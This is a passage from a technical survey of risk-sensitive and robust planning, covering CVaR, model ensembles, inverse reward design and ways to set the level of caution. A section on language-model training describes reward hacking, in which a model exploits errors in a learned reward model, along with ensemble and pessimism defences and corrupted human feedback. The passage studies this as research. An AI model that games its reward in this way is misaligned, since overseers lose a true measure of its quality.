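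To keep dynamic programming possible, Han and colleagues apply both measures again at every step, so the adversary can choose a different model each time. Suppose the driver must make one trip on each of two roads, and knows that one has an accident probability of 0.01 and the other 0.09, but not which is which. The expected total is 29 whichever road is the dangerous one. Averaging over outcomes within each model and applying CVaR at α = 0.5 across models at every step gives a total of 36.2, because the calculation treats both roads as dangerous.

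Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, replace the posterior with an uncertainty set and minimise the highest CVaR over all models in the set. They claim that if the set allows each transition probability to grow by a factor of up to K, this highest CVaR equals the CVaR in the nominal model at the stricter level α/K. The claim is correct for one step. With α = 0.5 and K = 2, the short road's accident probability can rise from 0.05 to 0.1, which gives a CVaR of 28, the same as in the nominal model at level 0.25.

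The claim fails over several steps because K limits how much the model can raise the probability of each transition, while static CVaR at level α/K applies a single limit to the whole path. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twice and each head costs 1, with α = 1 and K = 2. The set of candidate models includes one in which both tosses always come up heads, so the worst expected cost is 2. Static CVaR at level α/K = 0.5 underestimates this as 1.5. Nested CVaR at level 0.5 gives the correct figure of 2 because it applies the limit separately at each toss.

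Ni and Lai also let K vary with the state and action, which suits a planner who trusts some parts of the model more than others. In their experiment, they reuse Chow and colleagues' grid and show the chosen routes and estimated risks. They don't count failures on altered maps, so the experiment provides no direct evidence that the method protects against model errors.

### Errors that all the candidates share

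The main weakness of using several models is that they can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose the driver has records of 10,000 summer trips, 500 of which ended in an accident. The posterior puts the accident probability between about 0.046 and 0.054, and the tail across models at α = 0.05 is only 14.9. If the probability in winter is 0.12, the true expected cost in winter is 20.8. More summer records would narrow the posterior and make the driver more confident in the wrong choice.

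Networks in an ensemble have the same problem when they are trained on the same data and built on the same assumptions. Each network in 1R2R, for example, predicts a normal distribution. If a robot at a junction ends up either far to the left or far to the right, every network may predict a broad spread around the middle. The predictions would agree, so σ_E and the penalty for model uncertainty would be close to zero, even though every prediction had the wrong shape.

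Tail risk of outcomes can help here because it is not limited to the candidate models. With the summer records, the CVaR of a single trip's cost at α = 0.4 is 21.25, which is above the true winter cost of 20.8. This is equivalent to treating accidents as 2.5 times as likely as they are in a typical candidate. The protection weakens for the average cost over a long series of trips, because chance then contributes little to the tail, and even mixed tail risk falls back towards the range of the candidates.

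Varying the models in some respects can partly protect against errors in others. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopping policy on simulators that all had a torso mass of 6 but differed in friction, damping and joint inertia. The policy also worked across a broad range of other masses, though a narrower range than a policy trained with different masses. This is probably because a gait that tolerates changes in friction is stable enough to tolerate some change in mass. Such protection isn't guaranteed, and it depends on the missing variation having effects similar to those of the variation included.

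Data from the real environment can correct a shared error if the prior gives the true model some probability. In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues started with a distribution of simulators far from the true mass and friction, and updated it after each real run. After five runs, the policy could hop without falling, and after 11 it performed well. Training from scratch without a simulator would have taken more than 20,000 runs to match it. The updates reweight candidates, so they cannot reach a model that started with zero probability. The researchers also found them less reliable when the true model started with a very low probability. The first few real runs also take place before the error is corrected, when a fall may do the most damage.

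## Errors in the reward or cost function

The adversary behind CVaR can change the probability of an accident but not its cost, so even the strictest α can fail when a cost is misstated. Suppose a delivery robot can cross unfamiliar ground at a stated cost of 10 or take a detour at a cost of 16, and its model treats both costs as certain. The CVaR is then 10 for crossing and 16 for the detour at every α, so lowering α would not stop the robot from crossing, even if the ground would wreck its wheels.

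A risk measure can help if the planner applies it across several hypotheses about the costs. Suppose the ground is harmless with probability 0.9, in which case crossing costs 10, and damaging with probability 0.1, in which case crossing costs 60. The average cost of crossing is then 15, so a risk-neutral robot still crosses. At α = 0.5, the CVaR across the hypotheses is (0.1 × 60 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 20, so the robot takes the detour. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 60, the cost under the harmful hypothesis. As with candidate transition models, the CVaR is at least as high as the cost under any hypothesis whose probability is α or more. The planner still needs a source for the hypotheses and their probabilities.

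### The stated reward as evidence

One source of error is the reward function the designer wrote. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat this function as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind, so a stated reward is weak evidence about what the designer wants in situations they never considered.

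In their model, the reward of a path is a weighted sum of features, wᵀφ, where the features might count the grass, dirt and lava cells on the path. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average features of a robot that follows them in the training environment. The posterior over the true weights w is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior, β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function that the designer might have written. If the training environment has no lava, every path there has a lava count of zero. The lava weight then drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). As long as the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior, whatever weight the designer gave it.

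Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test maps, 5% of the cells were lava, which the designer had not considered. The planner sampled reward weights from the posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples, which corresponds to CVaR as α approaches zero. A robot using this planner reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through it.

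In a harder version without a lava feature, each cell produced 50 numerical measurements whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. The risk-averse robot still avoided lava in most runs. Both robots did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and then assigned rewards to the labels. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as target.

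All the unfamiliar terrain in these tests was harmful, so any aversion to novelty would have appeared to work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and suggest that it should ask the designer. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the features were colour values, for example, a weighted sum of them probably could not describe what the designer wanted.

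### Where each hypothesis puts its zero

A worst case over reward functions can depend on an arbitrary constant. Adding 100 to the cost of every plan under one hypothesis doesn't change which plan is best under that hypothesis, but it can change the robot's decision:

| Hypothesis | Cost of crossing | Cost of detour |
|---|---|---|
| Ground harmful | 60 | 16 |
| Ground harmless | 10 | 16 |
| Ground harmless, with 100 added | 110 | 116 |

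With the original costs, the worst cases are 60 for crossing and 16 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. After the change they are 110 and 116, so the robot crosses. A robot that minimises CVaR at α = 0.5 switches in the same way. Translation invariance doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the same constant is added under every hypothesis. A risk-neutral robot doesn't switch, because the constant raises both averages by 90. The problem also doesn't arise when only the transition probabilities are uncertain, because all the candidate models share one cost function.

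Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and reply that rewards need a reference point. The planner can subtract the cost of a baseline plan under each hypothesis, which cancels any constant added to the costs. If the detour is the baseline, its relative cost is always 0, while crossing costs 6 less if the ground is harmless and 44 more if it is harmful. The detour therefore has the better worst case, and the robot takes it whatever constant is added under each hypothesis.

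But the choice of baseline now matters instead. If crossing is the baseline, the detour costs 6 more than crossing in the worst case, so the robot crosses. When choosing between two plans, a worst-case planner abandons the baseline only if the other plan is better under every hypothesis. People can at least discuss a baseline, unlike a constant buried in a cost function. The baseline should be a plan that is acceptable if the robot learns nothing more. For example, staying put may be a good baseline in a warehouse but a terrible one on a motorway.

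Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in the training environment, and a measure of the total reward available on all possible paths. Average training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training map for the robot to find a similar path. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

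A baseline also doesn't determine the scale of the costs under each hypothesis. Doubling all the costs under the harmful hypothesis doesn't change the best plan under that hypothesis, but it raises the extra cost of crossing from 44 to 88. Crossing then costs 3.4 more than the detour on average, instead of 1 less, so even a risk-neutral robot switches to the detour.

### Balancing the average and the tail

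Planning for the worst sample ignores how probable each hypothesis is. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace it with a weighted sum. Their method, BROIL, is for systems that learn what to do from demonstrations, which usually fit many reward functions. In terms of costs, it chooses the policy π that minimises

λ · E[J(π, c)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[J(π, c)]

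where J(π, c) is the policy's expected cost under cost function c, and both the average and the CVaR are taken over the posterior for c. Setting λ = 1 gives the risk-neutral policy and λ = 0 considers only the tail. To fix the scale, Brown and colleagues give every sampled set of weights a length of one when they infer rewards from demonstrations.

This problem is easier to solve than static CVaR over outcomes. A policy's expected cost, J, is the sum over states and actions of each cost times the expected discounted number of visits. J is linear in those visits, so Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns the problem into one linear programme. Because J already averages over luck, the planner doesn't have to track the running cost, but BROIL also gives no protection against bad luck. A grid with 3,600 states took 119 seconds to solve on a laptop, compared with about two hours for Chow and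 colleagues' similar grid.

In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. The cost of doing nothing was low on average but had a long tail that grew as the machine aged. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 cost functions and used α = 0.01 (0.99 in their notation). With λ = 1 the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0 it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages of wear and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly reduced the tail cost for a small increase in the average cost. The tail contains only 20 of the 2,000 samples, so the exact trade-off may depend heavily on a few of them. Replacing parts at random also hedges only on average, as in a factory with hundreds of machines, because the owner of a single machine either replaces its parts or doesn't.

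The other test used a grid of white and red cells and a single demonstration that stayed on white. The demonstration suggested that red was worse, but not by how much. With 2,000 posterior samples and α = 0.05, the risk-neutral policy took a shortcut through red cells. The policy that minimised CVaR relative to the demonstrator's cost avoided red completely. Without that baseline, the CVaR-minimising policy crossed one red cell, because white cells might also have a high cost and a longer route crosses more of them.

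Both versions of BROIL beat two earlier methods, but Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the posterior that BROIL had optimised. The comparison therefore tests the optimisation but not whether the posterior was right. A follow-up paper, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), notes that the posterior can also come from people's preferences between demonstrations or from inverse reward design.

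### Reward models learned from human judgements

Developers train language models partly on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers to match their choices. Training then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Beyond some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, because the language model is exploiting errors in the reward model. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the errors are in the objective.

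*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to prevent overoptimisation. The researchers trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. It labelled the training data and measured the true quality of the results. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

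They first used the scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. All three rules improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for departing from the original model prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

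These gains were measured with the gold model, which was itself a language model trained to predict preferences, so any error it shared with all five reward models would not have shown up. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in the final training on preferences. Several kinds of reward hacking persisted with both types of ensemble because all the members made similar mistakes.

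Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are all versions of entropic risk. For scores r₁, …, r_K, where higher is better, the cautious score is

−(1/θ) · log[ (1/K) · Σ exp(−θrᵢ) ]

The entropic score approaches the mean of the scores when θ is very small and the lowest score when θ is very large. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus θ/2 times the variance. For other distributions, this variance penalty can be too large. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it 0. With θ = 20, the entropic score is 0.08, but the variance formula gives −0.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The paper is purely theoretical, and Hahami and colleagues stress that caution helps only if the spread of the scores reflects how wrong they might be.

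The choice of zero is also a problem here. Comparisons between answers to the same question show only differences in reward, so each reward model's scores can include a different arbitrary constant for each question. Suppose one model gives answers X and Y scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 3. The minimum favours X, by 2 to 1. Adding 5 to the first model's scores leaves its ranking unchanged, but the minimum now favours Y, by 3 to 2. The mean favours X in both cases. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts each model's average reward on data held out from its training before taking the minimum, which makes the typical answer in that data the baseline.

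### When the reward models err alike

No rule for combining scores can detect an error that all the reward models share, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were that much better. The minimum, variance and CVaR of the scores are therefore also the same, so only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases.

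Partly shared errors reduce the value of a larger ensemble. If J reward models have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The estimate is rough because the researchers measured errors against another learned model. Random noise in that model looks like an error that the other four share, while a mistake that all five make disappears from the measurement.

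Afrin and Shihab also tested whether cautious ways of combining reward models' scores work better than averaging them. A small language model produced 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored the answers to choose one per problem. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer for 12 problems, choosing by the minimum gave 13, and using the best single model gave 9. Perfect selection would have given 44. The five-model ensemble raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) over the average for the five models used singly, and its scores were less inflated. But no rule for combining scores was reliably better than the mean at choosing correct answers. The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit from caution.

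Two other papers from 2026 also find limits. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a language model was trained on the average judgement of four models, including itself. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the average judgement kept improving. The experiment did not test a more cautious rule than averaging. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports that keeping a model closer to its reference behaviour during training on fixed data, a common form of caution, can make reward hacking worse once the model starts learning from new answers.

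### Corrupted comparisons

Someone may also falsify the human judgements on purpose. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study a system that maximises the static CVaR of its reward over K runs but never observes the reward. After each run, a person says whether it was better than a fixed reference run. An adversary sees each answer and can reverse up to C of the K answers. Ni and Lai assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the system knows an upper limit on C. The fixed reference run also sets a common zero for all the reward hypotheses.

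A false answer does most damage when it concerns a combination of features about which the system has little information. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to such comparisons, which limits how far each reversal can move the estimated reward. If the system knows the transition probabilities, its regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable CVaR, is at most of order

(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

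ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here κ reflects how strongly a difference in reward affects people's answers. Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.02 multiplies the first term by about 3.2 and the corruption term by 10. The extra weight that CVaR gives to bad runs also multiplies any errors in their rewards.

The algorithm is cautious about outcomes but optimistic about rewards, because it picks the reward function with the highest CVaR among those that fit the comparisons. This optimism suits a system that can discover its mistakes over thousands of runs, but a robot encountering lava for the first time needs to be pessimistic about rewards.

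Ni and Lai tested the method on a small simulated problem with nine possible policies, four outcomes and α = 0.2. Over 6,000 runs, four kinds of adversary could each reverse up to 20 answers. The table gives the range of average regret across the four kinds of adversary; lower is better.

| Transition probabilities | With weighting | Without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 2,603–2,700 | 5,367–5,505 |
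| Learned from experience | 3,559–3,630 | 5,943–6,026 |

Weighting roughly halved regret when the system knew the transition probabilities. A third method, which ignored the possibility of corruption, sometimes had lower regret than either of the other two, because it used a narrower range of reward functions and explored less. But with 80 reversals, none of the ten trials kept the true reward within that range throughout learning, so the method's theoretical guarantee no longer applied.

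## What caution costs on average, and how to set it

In the two-road example, the long road carries no risk of an accident and costs only 1.5 more per trip than the short road's average in the planner's model. Suppose that roadworks close the long road, and the only alternative to the short road is a detour that always costs 50. At α = 0.1 the short road's CVaR is 55, so a driver who minimises CVaR takes the detour, which costs 35.5 more per trip than the short road's average of 14.5.

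The detour has the lower expected cost only if 10 + 90p exceeds 50, which requires an accident probability above 0.444, about nine times the modelled 0.05. The driver's records of five accidents in 100 trips put the highest plausible probability at 0.113, where the short road's expected cost is 20.2. If the only possible probabilities were 0.05 and 0.5, the highest value available to the adversary at α = 0.1, the driver would have to be at least 88% sure of 0.5 for the detour to have the lower expected cost. CVaR leads to the detour because it compares only the worst cases, 55 for the short road and 50 for the detour, and gives no weight to the detour's extra expected cost of 35.5 when the model is right.

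### The trade-off curve

Every policy has two scores, its expected cost in the nominal model and its highest expected cost over a set of possible models. A policy is efficient if no other policy with the same worst case has a lower nominal cost. Plotting the scores of the efficient policies gives a trade-off curve, which shows how much nominal performance the planner must give up for each improvement in the worst case.

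With the adversary at α = 0.1, the short road has an average of 14.5 and a worst case of 55. The long road scores 16 on both measures, and the detour scores 50 on both. Moving from the short road to the long road raises the average by 1.5 and lowers the worst case by 39, so the average rises by about 0.04 for each unit the worst case falls. Moving from the short road to the detour raises the average by 35.5 and lowers the worst case by only 5, a rise of 7.1 per unit.

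Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), find the curve by minimising

λ × nominal cost + (1 − λ) × worst-case cost

for every weight λ between 0 and 1. (They maximise rewards in most of the paper.) The weight sets the highest price the planner will pay. At λ = 0.5 the planner gives up at most one unit of nominal cost for each unit of improvement in the worst case, and therefore accepts the long road but refuses the detour. Xu and Mannor prove that every efficient policy minimises the weighted sum for some λ, provided that policies may randomise.

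If only the rewards are uncertain, an algorithm can compute the whole curve. Each state's rewards must lie in a region bounded by linear inequalities, and the worst case in one state must not depend on the other states. The problem is then a linear programme whose objective changes with λ. The algorithm starts with the most robust policy at λ = 0, raises λ until another policy becomes better, and repeats from there. The same policy stays optimal over an interval of λ, so there are only finitely many to find. Their number can grow exponentially in theory, but the method works well in practice.

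Xu and Mannor tried it on a machine that wears out in stages. At each stage the operator can replace the machine at a known cost or keep running it at an uncertain one. The policy with the lowest nominal cost cost 16.79 in the nominal model and 29.28 in the worst case, while the most robust policy cost 18.76 and 25.68. Full robustness raised the nominal cost by 12% and lowered the worst-case cost by 12%. Because the trade-off curve between the two costs is convex, the first reductions in worst-case cost add the least to the nominal cost, and an intermediate policy can achieve much of the full reduction with a proportionally smaller increase in nominal cost.

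Uncertain transition probabilities are harder. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, with rewards converted to costs, a run takes an upper or a lower branch with equal probability. The lower branch always leads to a junction. The upper branch ends at no cost in the nominal model but leads to the same junction in the worst case. At the junction, the planner chooses between an option that costs 5 and a gamble that costs 2 in the nominal model and 6 in the worst case.

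With equal weights, the best action depends on how the run reached the junction. After the lower branch, the gamble's two costs average 4, so the gamble is better than paying 5. After the upper branch, only the worst case matters, because a run in the nominal model would never have reached the junction that way. The gamble then costs 6, so the planner should pay 5.

Xu and Mannor conclude that finding the best compromise is intractable in general. Their example shows that the planner must remember the past, but that alone doesn't make a problem intractable. Static CVaR policies also depend on the past, yet the running-cost method finds them by adding a single number to the state.

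### Combining the average with the tail

The running-cost method also works if the planner minimises BROIL's weighted sum for the total cost C of a run, λ · E[C] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α(C).

For a fixed threshold w, this amounts to minimising the nominal expectation of λC + ((1 − λ)/α)(C − w)⁺. This expression depends only on the total cost, so the planner can work backwards with the allowance in the state, as before, and then search over w.

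The guarantee is weaker than with CVaR alone. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the adversary can make an outcome at most 5.5 times as likely, rather than ten times, and cannot make any outcome less than half as likely. As before, the short road scores 34.75, which covers accident probabilities up to 0.275, well above the highest plausible value.

Alternatively, the planner can treat CVaR as a constraint:

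minimise E[C] subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ b

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) develops learning algorithms for this problem and for a version that limits the probability of a high cost. The limit b also bounds the policy's true expected cost under any model error within the budget of 1/α. A haulage firm that could survive an average cost of 60 per trip might set b = 60 at α = 0.1, which allows the short road. At b = 50 the driver must take the detour, and at b = 40 neither road qualifies. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* criticises constraints because it can be hard to find a limit that some policy can meet and that produces the desired degree of caution.

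A constraint can select policies that no weighted sum would. Suppose a third road has an average cost of 40 and a CVaR of 52. Under a CVaR limit of 53 it is the best choice, because the short road breaks the limit and the detour has a higher average. But no value of λ makes it the best choice under the weighted sum, which ranks it above the detour only if λ is at least 0.17 and above the short road only if λ is at most 0.11.

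This matters because the learning algorithms replace the constraint with a penalty. They minimise E[C] + μ(CVaR_α(C) − b) and adjust the multiplier μ. For any fixed μ, this is again a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues object that earlier work on CVaR constraints did not establish a meaningful relation between the penalised problem and the original. Their own version is exact under certain conditions, mainly that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint.

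However, Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to the costs of individual steps, weighted by how often they occur, rather than to the total cost of a run. In the earlier ten-step example at α = 0.1, this gives a total of 10, the same as nested CVaR.

### Using up the slack outside the tail

Some caution raises the average cost without lowering CVaR. Suppose the driver's van breaks down before departure with probability 0.1, at a cost of 100. Otherwise the driver chooses between the short road and the long road. At α = 0.1, the breakdowns make up the whole tail, so the CVaR is 100 whichever road the driver plans to take. Planning to take the short road instead of the long one lowers the average cost from 24.4 to 23.05.

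Chow and colleagues' value-iteration algorithm would choose the long road here. The adversary makes the breakdown certain, so whenever the van starts, the running risk level falls to zero and the algorithm minimises the worst possible cost. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* calls this unnecessarily conservative and proposes a lexicographic rule that picks the policy with the lowest average cost among those that achieve the lowest possible CVaR. In practice, the policy starts cautiously and takes more chances once the run can no longer affect the tail.

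On all four test problems, including a road network with journey times from real traffic sensors, the paper reports a significantly lower average cost than the existing method, with the same CVaR. Since the new method builds on the recursion that Hau and colleagues later refuted, it may not always find the lowest CVaR to begin with.

Choosing the plan with the lower average has no downside only if the model is right. In the van example, an accident probability of 0.08 would make the short road the worse choice again, and the lexicographic driver would average 1.08 more per trip than one who planned to take the long road. The guarantee doesn't reflect this loss because its bound is 100 for both plans. The CVaR at α = 0.5 does differ, at 36.1 with the short road and 32.8 with the long road. Two policies with equal protection against the worst errors can differ in their protection against smaller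 ones.

### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

A high worst-case cost may be unavoidable. Minimax regret allows for this by comparing each policy's cost with that of the best policy under each model, then choosing the policy whose largest excess cost is smallest. Suppose the accident probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The short road costs at most 5 more than the better route, when the probability is 0.5. The detour costs up to 40 more, when the probability is 0. Minimax regret therefore selects the short road.

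Rigter developed an approximate method for sequential problems and corrected an earlier claim that the method was exact under certain assumptions. Under minimax regret, adding an option that the planner never takes can also change the choice between two others. Suppose the driver could instead accept a contract to tow crashed cars from the short road. The contract costs the driver 60 if there are no accidents and 5 if half of all trips end in one. The largest regret is now 50 for the short road, 45 for the detour and 50 for the contract, so the driver switches from the short road to the detour.

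Businesses often already have a policy in use and want to know that a new one will not be worse. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) describes a planner that minimises the largest amount by which the new policy's cost could exceed this baseline's under any plausible model. Keeping the baseline would make that difference zero, so the chosen policy cannot do worse than the baseline if the true model is among the plausible ones.

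Baseline regret compares the two policies under the same model. A more common test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. If the accident probability lies between 0.02 and 0.113, the short road costs between 11.8 and 20.2. A change that saved 2 on every trip would lower this to between 9.8 and 18.2, but it would fail the common test because 18.2 is above 11.8. The short road would even fail that test against itself. A system that minimises baseline regret would accept the change, because it saves 2 under every model.

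Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard and that the best policy may need to randomise. In their example, one change to the baseline gains 1 under the first of two models and nothing under the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them by coin toss gains 0.5 on average under both models.

If the planner knows exactly what the baseline's actions lead to, the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP, which is easy to solve. Petrik and colleagues therefore suggest assuming the model has no error for those actions. This is reasonable when the data came from running the baseline, but it weakens the guarantee where those data are sparse. They report that this approximation clearly outperformed standard robust planning in their tests when the model was uncertain.

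The table shows the driver's choices under each rule, with α = 0.1 and accident probabilities from 0 to 0.5.

| Rule | Short road or detour | Short road or long road |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | Short road | Short road |
| Lowest CVaR | Detour | Long road |
| Equal weights on the average and CVaR | Short road | Long road |
| Lowest average with a CVaR of at most 60 | Short road | Short road |
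| Minimax regret | Short road | Long road |
| Baseline regret | Whichever the driver uses now | Whichever the driver uses now |

Equal weights and minimax regret both favour protection when it requires a small sacrifice, but not when it requires a large one. Baseline regret never leads to a switch in this example because each road is worse than the other at some accident probability in the range.

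### Measured costs of caution

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* measures the trade-off in a simulation of a household that chooses how much to spend and save each period. Income ranges from 1 to 5 and averages 3.8 in the model. The survey computed a standard policy and two robust ones, which guard against nearby income distributions by penalising KL divergence. It then tested all three on incomes that averaged 2.4, with the lowest income six times as likely as in the model. A fourth policy, the oracle, was computed using the lower-income distribution. The table gives discounted costs, which are the survey's rewards with the sign changed.

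| Policy | Cost when the model is right | Cost with lower incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.941 | 8.694 |
| Mildly robust | 4.942 | 8.672 |
| More robust | 4.948 | 8.486 |
| Oracle | 5.465 | 7.606 |

The survey reports that the standard policy's result worsened by 76.0% when incomes fell, compared with 71.5% for the more robust policy and 39.2% for the oracle. Each percentage is relative to the policy's own result in the original model, so the oracle's figure is smaller partly because it did poorly there. In the lower-income setting, the more robust policy closed 19% of the gap between the standard policy and the oracle.

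This modest protection required very little sacrifice. The more robust policy did 0.007 worse when the model was right and 0.208 better when it was wrong, losing about 0.03 for each unit gained. Moving from there to the oracle's policy would lose a further 0.517 and gain 0.880, or 0.59 for each unit gained. The household would need to be much more worried about lower incomes to justify the second step.

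*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) tested robust planning on a gambling game. A gambler starts with 5 units, bets any whole number of them each turn, and wins the game by reaching 10. Before each bet, the planner searches through simulated runs that use an assumed probability of winning a bet. The robust versions plan for the worst model within a set distance of the simulator. The researchers planned with a winning probability of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, then played with other probabilities, repeating each test 100 times.

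They report that the standard planner failed badly when it assumed a probability of 0.5 or more and the true one was lower, while the robust planners did better. They attribute this to the standard planner making large single bets and the robust planners making small ones, but basic probability theory suggests the opposite effect. The table gives the chance of winning the game under the two simplest strategies.

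| True probability of winning a bet | One bet of 5 units | Repeated bets of 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 99.9% |

When the odds are against the gambler, no strategy beats staking everything at once, so a planner that made one large bet would have lost little by assuming the wrong probability. The reported results would make more sense if the standard planner had made small bets and the robust ones large bets. In this game, small bets depend heavily on the model being right, even though they look prudent. Suppose the model puts the chance of winning each bet at 0.6. Replacing small bets with one large bet, to guard against a lower true probability, reduces the chance of winning the game from 88% to 60% if the model is right, but raises it from 12% to 40% if the true probability is 0.4.

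Dam and colleagues also varied the size of the set of models while planning with a probability of 0.6. Small sets gave better results when the true probability was 0.6 or higher, and large sets did when it was lower.

### When caution looks free

In a second test by Dam and colleagues, robust planners did better than the standard planner even when the model was exactly right. The task was to cross a small frozen lake without falling into a hole. With a slip probability of 0.3 in both the model and the test, the standard planner succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 35% and 32% for two of the robust versions. The researchers suggest that robust planning encourages more reliable decisions even without model error.

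But when a model is right, no policy can beat the best policy for that model, so the standard planner must have failed to find it. Another result supports this. When the standard planner assumed that the ice was not slippery at all, it succeeded 71% of the time at the same true slip probability of 0.3, seven times as often as when it used the true model.

A stock-control test in the survey shows the same effect on a smaller scale. A neural network learned the distribution of future rewards, then chose orders by either the average or the worst 5% of outcomes. The cautious version had a higher average reward, 36.4 compared with 34.9, and a slightly better tail. The exact risk-neutral solution had an average of 40.4 and a better tail than either. A planner should check how close the ordinary policy is to the true optimum before concluding that caution improves the tail without lowering the average.

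### Choosing α

The planner can choose α from the errors that seem plausible and check it by experiment, as follows.

1. Build altered models that represent those errors, such as the accident probability at the top of its confidence interval or a robot that slips slightly more often.
2. For a candidate policy, calculate its expected cost in each altered model. Find the α at which its CVaR in the nominal model equals that cost. The strictest of these levels covers every error on the list.
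3. Compute policies for a range of levels around this one, such as α = 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Record the average cost and CVaR of each in the nominal model.
4. Run every policy in the altered models, adding some with errors that CVaR does not cover, such as misstated costs and missing hazards.
5. Choose the mildest level that gives acceptable results, and stop where further protection becomes expensive.

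The second step avoids the path condition, which is far too strict for errors like the slipping robot's. The result depends on the policy, so the planner should repeat the calculation for its final policy.

At α = 0.44, the level that covers the highest plausible accident probability, the driver takes the long road but not the detour. The data support enough caution to accept the long road's extra 1.5, but nowhere near enough to accept the detour's extra 35.5.

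Choosing the best level of caution by experiment brings back the optimiser's curse. If the planner tries 20 levels on ten altered maps and keeps the one with the lowest cost, that cost will tend to be too low. Testing the chosen level on a new set of altered maps gives a fairer estimate.

The survey mentions another way to set the degree of caution, which Barillas and colleagues proposed in 2009. They ask how often a statistical test on the available data would mistake the nominal model for the worst-case model, or the reverse. If it almost never would, the planner is guarding against a model that the data would already have ruled out. With 100 trips, the best test for telling an accident probability of 0.05 from one of 0.113, the worst case at α = 0.44, is wrong about 12% of the time. For 0.05 and 0.5, the worst case at α = 0.1, it is wrong less than once in ten million times. By this standard,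 α = 0.44 is reasonable and α = 0.1 is excessive. However, the test relies on past records, so it doesn't help if next winter's roads are unlike those in the records.

### The expected-utility objection

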